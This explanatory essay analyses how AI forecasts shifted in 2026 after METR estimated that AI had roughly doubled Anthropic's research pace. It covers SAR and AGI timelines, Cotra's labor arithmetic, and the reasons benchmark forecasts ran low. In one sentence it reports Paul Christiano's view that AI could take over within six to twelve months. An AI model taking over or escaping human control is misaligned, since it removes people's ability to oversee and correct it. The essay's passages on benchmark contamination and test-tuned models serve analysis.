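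### From a doubled pace to SAR in 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues converted its figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, which is close to their estimate.

Starting from 1.4 instead gives 1.32. Ryan Greenblatt, whose timelines had been longer than the AI Futures Project's, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Mowshowitz. Whether he was almost exactly right or badly wrong depends on whether the index should include other companies' models.

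The group then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
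| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method used the AI Futures Model, which produces thousands of possible futures, each with different settings. The group discarded the futures that didn't match the estimated speed-up and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates came out later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the remaining futures.

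In August, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the model's chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual fraction of the model's possible futures. The group took the result as a sign that something in the model was wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. If the model was wrong about the present, its predictions for the following three months are less trustworthy.

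METR's estimate may not justify a large update from such a low prior probability. A forecaster who really believed in August that there was a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 would need strong evidence to reach 50%. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it was smaller, since 0.96 / 0.04 = 24. Evidence only five times as likely would take her to about 17%. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration doesn't look strong enough to take her to 50%. But a forecaster can also decide that the 4% was a mistake, and the group had good reason to, since Anthropic had been publishing signs of acceleration for months.

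All the members who gave forecasts came to expect SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and said METR's assessment was the biggest reason.

### Cotra's calculation of how much faster researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the result was even more dramatic than it sounded. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work about ten times as fast.

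Cotra first divides progress into better algorithms and more computing power. AI research speeds up only the algorithms. If each used to supply half of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

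Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that computing power and research labor matter equally, so if computing power stays the same, progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of labor. Making that progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that roughly ten times as much labor is needed, a figure she calls very uncertain.

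She compares this with reports from Anthropic staff that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In METR's own 2025 trial, programmers believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. The agreement between ten and twelve may be a coincidence.

Cotra gets superintelligence within a year by naively extending the acceleration. Her result is conditional on the acceleration compounding, so it is a weaker claim than a median forecast. In 2022, her median for transformative AI was 2040.

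Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In its share sale documents, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's conclusion is weaker if the years METR used for comparison included an unusually slow stretch, because the threshold is based on the fastest sustained rate.

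### Other forecasts that moved, and the objections

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training of language models from human feedback, expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. This forecast is for a possible takeover, so it can't be compared directly with median dates for AGI. Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed how slowly AI was becoming useful, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

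Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, moved his date before METR published anything. In October he said AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That would be 2028 or 2029, a little later than the AI Futures Project's dates for TED-AI.

Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. His view is therefore closer to the AI Futures Project's than his criticism might suggest.

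METR's figures can't resolve Tadepalli's more basic doubt, about the step from SAR to TED-AI, because they measure well-specified tasks. The assessors were unsure how far the improvement carried over to messier work. Brinsa makes the related point that a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can all produce nothing useful.

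Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists most of the same limitations and still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, because AI did very little AI research before 2025, so even a 1.3-fold speed-up caused by AI would matter. But a 1.3-fold speed-up would support a date of 2027 for SAR much less strongly than a 1.7-fold one does.

### Whether the reversals were responsiveness or noise

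Here is how the AI Futures Project's two main forecasters moved over the year:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2030, SAR in 2031 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

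Changing direction once is not a sign of a bad forecaster, but there is a rough limit on how much a good one should move. If she starts by giving an event a 30% chance, the squares of all her later changes, including the final one when she learns the answer, should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. Suppose she drops to 15%, returns to 30% and then rises to 60%. The squares of those changes add up to 0.135. Learning the answer will add 0.16 if the event happens or 0.36 if it doesn't, so the total will be above average but not unusual for a single question. If she swung between 30% and 60% every quarter for three years, the total would reach 1.08, and we could fairly call her forecasts noisy.

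The forecasters had different reasons for each change. In December they moved their dates later mostly to correct errors in the old model, not because AI was slowing down. The April revision was based on new measurements and a substantial amount of personal judgment. November's was the largest response to evidence, but much of that evidence wasn't new. Anthropic had said in August that its speed-up was still below 2x, which doesn't suggest a small one. Mowshowitz notes that the company also published an estimate of at least 1.5x alongside Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, and he asks what people had expected METR to find.

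His criticism is persuasive, and it applies to forecasters with some of the shortest timelines in the field. If they had taken Anthropic's statements more seriously in the summer, they would have revised their dates sooner and in smaller steps. They had reason to be cautious, because a company's claims about its own progress deserve some distrust until an outsider checks them. METR's access provided that outside check, which was useful even where the numbers were already familiar.

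The November forecasts also depend heavily on one another. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both started from METR's assessment, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for their comments on her article. If METR revises its estimate down toward 1.4, most of these forecasters will have to move their dates later.

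## What errors about benchmarks say about AGI dates

Since 2021, experts and superforecasters have mostly predicted lower benchmark scores than AI went on to get. This may mean that their AGI dates are too late as well, depending partly on why they got the scores wrong. Only some kinds of mistake would significantly distort a forecast of AGI in 2050.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Many of the recent misses come from misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Benjamin Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, while Ajeya Cotra stayed closer to the old one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains how she forecast METR's time horizon in January 2026, when the longest was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in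 case the recent trend continued. At one doubling every four months, the recent trend would have reached about 50 hours, above her 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Hedging between two trends is reasonable, because if each is equally likely to continue, a median between them is as likely to be too high as too low. But whichever trend continues, all the forecasts made this way miss in the same direction. The low forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are therefore closer to one shared mistake than to a dozen separate ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that some experts deny that AI forecasting has a special problem.

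People who expect a jump can also overshoot. In AI Digest's survey, Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast before o3's announcement was about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7%, while the median afterward was about 10% above it. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review had thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

Todd's other mistake was to expect scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% three years later, while doubling each year gives 32%. Doubling is often the better guide at low scores, though it can't continue near 100%. The gap between the two methods grows with the length of the forecast, so a forecaster who assumes fixed yearly gains toward AGI could be wrong by decades.

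Reliance on historical base rates could also distort long forecasts. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 26 years, or about 4% a year, so the forecast was close to the base rate. But that rate describes people working without AI. The AI forecasting systems made the same error even though they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which suggests that the usual methods are at fault, not just a lack of effort.

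Some forecasters had outdated information. AI Digest told its respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds of solving a problem would triple. Tripling them from 45% gives 71%, so the outdated figure explains almost half of the 20-point miss. On OSWorld, some respondents forecast low scores because they thought the tasks required AI to interpret images of the screen. Epoch AI points out that AI could do much of the test without a graphical interface, which few people knew at the time.

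Better information would quickly fix this last kind of error, and the correction would barely change a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. Reading scores linearly and relying on base rates are more serious because they could affect any long-range forecast about AI.

### Optimists and people with something to sell

Other pressures make AGI dates too early. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer surveys about it. Müller and Bostrom's poll provides a rough measure of this effect, since participants in AGI conferences gave dates about ten years earlier than the other groups. That difference is large, but much smaller than the gap between today's forecasts of 2028 and 2050.

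AI Digest's respondents were even more self-selected. Three quarters of them gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Selection explains why such a group gives early dates, but it can't explain why people who expected fast progress still underestimated AI companies' revenue by half.

Company leaders have a financial reason to predict early dates, since investors pay for what they expect AI to do. They also see models that outsiders don't. Their fairly good record on coding and mathematics could reflect that access, while their early dates for general intelligence could reflect the incentive. It is hard to separate the effects of access and incentive using the record.

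The incentives affect scores as well as predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

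An exaggerated forecast can also become less wrong because people believe it. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which started as an observation about computer chips and became a plan the industry followed. If forecasts of early AGI attract money and researchers, they may bring AGI forward somewhat, even if the people who made them mainly wanted to raise funds.

### Whether short-range errors carry over to distant dates

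To conclude that forecasters' AGI dates are too late because their benchmark forecasts were too low, we have to assume that they make similar errors over decades and over months, that benchmarks track progress toward AGI, and that the remaining work isn't much harder than what AI can already do.

To see whether accuracy on short-range questions was related to long-range views, the Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

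The finding concerns catastrophes rather than AGI dates, and many of the 38 questions weren't about AI. It also doesn't rule out a modest correlation. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15. If half of the variation in accuracy scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only 0.14 (0.2 × √0.5). But neither side can cite the XPT to show that better forecasters share its long-range views.

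AI Digest's survey gave a similar result for AGI dates. Respondents who expected AGI early did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it late.

A forecaster who is accurate one year may not be accurate the next. Cotra came third among the 421 respondents in forecasting 2025, but her forecast of time horizons for 2026 looked much too low within two months. Accuracy on benchmarks also doesn't always extend to other subjects. Respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. By Epoch AI's figures, those ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue, where respondents were overconfident.

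This matters because the arrival of AGI is a much less familiar kind of question than either. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists as one difficulty that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, defines long-term forecasts as those more than five years ahead and reports little research on how well they do. By that definition, most of the scored AI forecasts since 2021 are short- or mid-term.

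In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors in 2050 and to prove publishable theorems in 2059, and AI did both by 2026. These results are the best evidence that experts' distant dates can be far too late. But we can't yet know whether a forecast for 2050 was too early, so the only distant forecasts we can score in 2026 are those that were too late. We can check for errors in both directions among milestones that the same researchers expected by 2026, and some of those forecasts were too early while others were too late.

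### What a high score measures

A person can expect AGI late without expecting low benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. He and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI. If Erdil is right that they reveal less, AI could reach 94% on FrontierMath without giving him much reason to change his date.

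Benchmark scores can be misleading. Models train on enormous amounts of text, which may include the test questions. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly supplied missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time, a rate that is hard to reach without having seen the questions. Companies also train their models for particular tests, and outside evaluators often get lower scores than the developers report. OpenAI reported about 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score Epoch AI measured was 18.7%.

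Even a legitimate score can be hard to interpret. FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, so a model can sometimes reach the right one by informal reasoning, without a proof. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, which makes scores from before and after hard to compare.

Because companies train toward the tests, benchmark scores are weaker evidence about AGI. This doesn't excuse the forecasters' errors, since they were predicting the scores themselves and could have allowed for such training. Open Philanthropy's analysis of the 2019 Metaculus tournament found that users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on most other measures. We would expect this pattern if scores rise faster than the abilities they are supposed to represent.

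Later results fit that explanation less well. No model could have memorized the solutions to the open mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026, because nobody had found them yet. Revenue grew faster than forecast. The best agent's score on freelance projects, which people judge, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year. Benchmarks have therefore been a decent guide to progress in mathematics, software and well-described digital work. There is much less evidence that they show how well AI can choose research questions or run a long project with other people, which LEAP's definition of AGI also requires.

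### Whether the remaining work is harder

Today's methods have passed much harder tests than the programs of Simon's generation did, but the last abilities AI needs could still take the longest to develop. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

Thomas Kwa's timelines model suggests how much this could matter. At its middle settings, raising the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from 50% to 80% takes about a 50-fold increase in effective compute, or a year and a half at his assumed rate of growth. Raising it from 80% to 99% takes a further increase of about 9,000-fold, or three and a half years. But Kwa assumed the shape of the curve relating compute to the share of tasks, and nobody has measured it.

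Cotra gives a reason to expect the opposite, at least in software. Most year-long tasks are really collections of shorter ones. A test with a hundred simple sums takes a child most of an hour, but it is only a hundred short problems. If big software projects are similar, they would stop getting harder beyond a certain length, and AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces.

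She doubts that this will work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months, so AI would need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one. If horizons double every four months, that brings the forecast forward by only about six months. Forecasts therefore depend very much on whether her extreme version or her more cautious one is right, and companies are already testing this by running large teams of agents.

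### How far a faster pace moves the date

Suppose all three assumptions hold, and a forecaster at the end of 2026 expects AGI in 24 years, as LEAP's median of 2050 roughly implies. If she then learns that AI is progressing twice as fast as she assumed, the same progress takes 12 years, and her date moves 12 years earlier, to 2038. For AGI to arrive by the end of 2027, AI would have to progress 24 times as fast as she assumed.

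METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Dividing the 24 years by those figures gives a date for AGI between 2034 and 2045. This calculation still favors fast timelines, because it extends one company's progress on well-specified tasks to everything AGI requires.

It is also unclear what pace of progress a forecaster assumed when she predicted AGI in 2050. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks in about four years. Suppose she expected the same, but it takes one year. She could subtract the three years gained and move her AGI date to 2047, or decide that everything will happen four times as fast, which gives 2032. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over which response is right. Subtracting three years makes sense if she thinks most of the difficulty lies beyond METR's tasks, and the faster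 pace makes sense if she thinks the tasks are a fair sample of what remains.

The dates get much earlier if the pace keeps rising. If progress is now twice as fast as she assumed and the pace doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years AI has made (2*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) years' worth of the progress she expected. This is how long it takes to cover 24 years' worth, counting from December 2026:

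| What happens to the doubled pace | Time needed | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 12 years | 2038 |
| It doubles every two years | 4.7 years | 2031 |
| It doubles every year | 3.2 years | Early 2030 |
| It doubles every six months | 2.1 years | Around the start of 2029 |
| It doubles every two months | 11 months | November 2027 |

Compounding is therefore enough to move a date of 2050 to around 2030, but moving it to 2027 requires extraordinary compounding. By the end of the scenario in the last row, AI is progressing about 100 times as fast as she assumed. In Cotra's simple model, where computing power and research labor matter equally, this would require research labor to be roughly 40,000 times as productive, even before allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Even sustaining a doubled pace takes ever more labor, so doubling the pace doesn't necessarily lead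 to quadrupling it.

Most people who forecast 2027 have chosen a nearer target, and they wouldn't accept the 24 years to begin with. Lifland and colleagues' simplest method assumes no further acceleration and still reaches SAR by the end of 2027. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of SAR within 28 months, and halving that wait gives October 2027. SAR is a much lower threshold than LEAP's AGI, since a system could replace AI researchers and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. That is a stronger claim, because AI would have to go from automating research to beating experts at nearly everything within months.

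### Results that would favor earlier or later dates

On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew 27-fold in the 13 months to November 2026. The same growth over the next 13 months would take its score from 41% to about 95% by December 2027. A score of 60% would still be progress, but it would mean a sharp slowdown. These results would help decide between the two views:

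| What to watch | Would favor much earlier AGI dates | Would favor keeping later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress | It rises to three or four times the old rate | It falls back toward 1.4 times or less |
| Remote Labor Index | About 95% by the end of 2027 | Little improvement after 60% |
| Open-ended research | AI's papers score as well as the human originals | AI runs experiments well but still settles on poor hypotheses |
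| Software projects that take people months | Teams of agents finish them without help | Agents complete the pieces but can't fit them together |
| New tests with secret questions | Scores rise as fast as on public tests | Scores rise much more slowly than on public tests |

A high score on another mathematics test would add little evidence, since both sides already expect it. Evidence about the pace at Anthropic would be more useful, but outsiders can get it only if the company gives METR or someone else access again and lets them publish more of what they find.

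The next XPT questions come due in 2030. They include labor force participation in developed countries, the share of American GDP from software and information services, and the AGI question. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. But if the AI Futures Project is right, AI will have taken over AI research well before those results come in.
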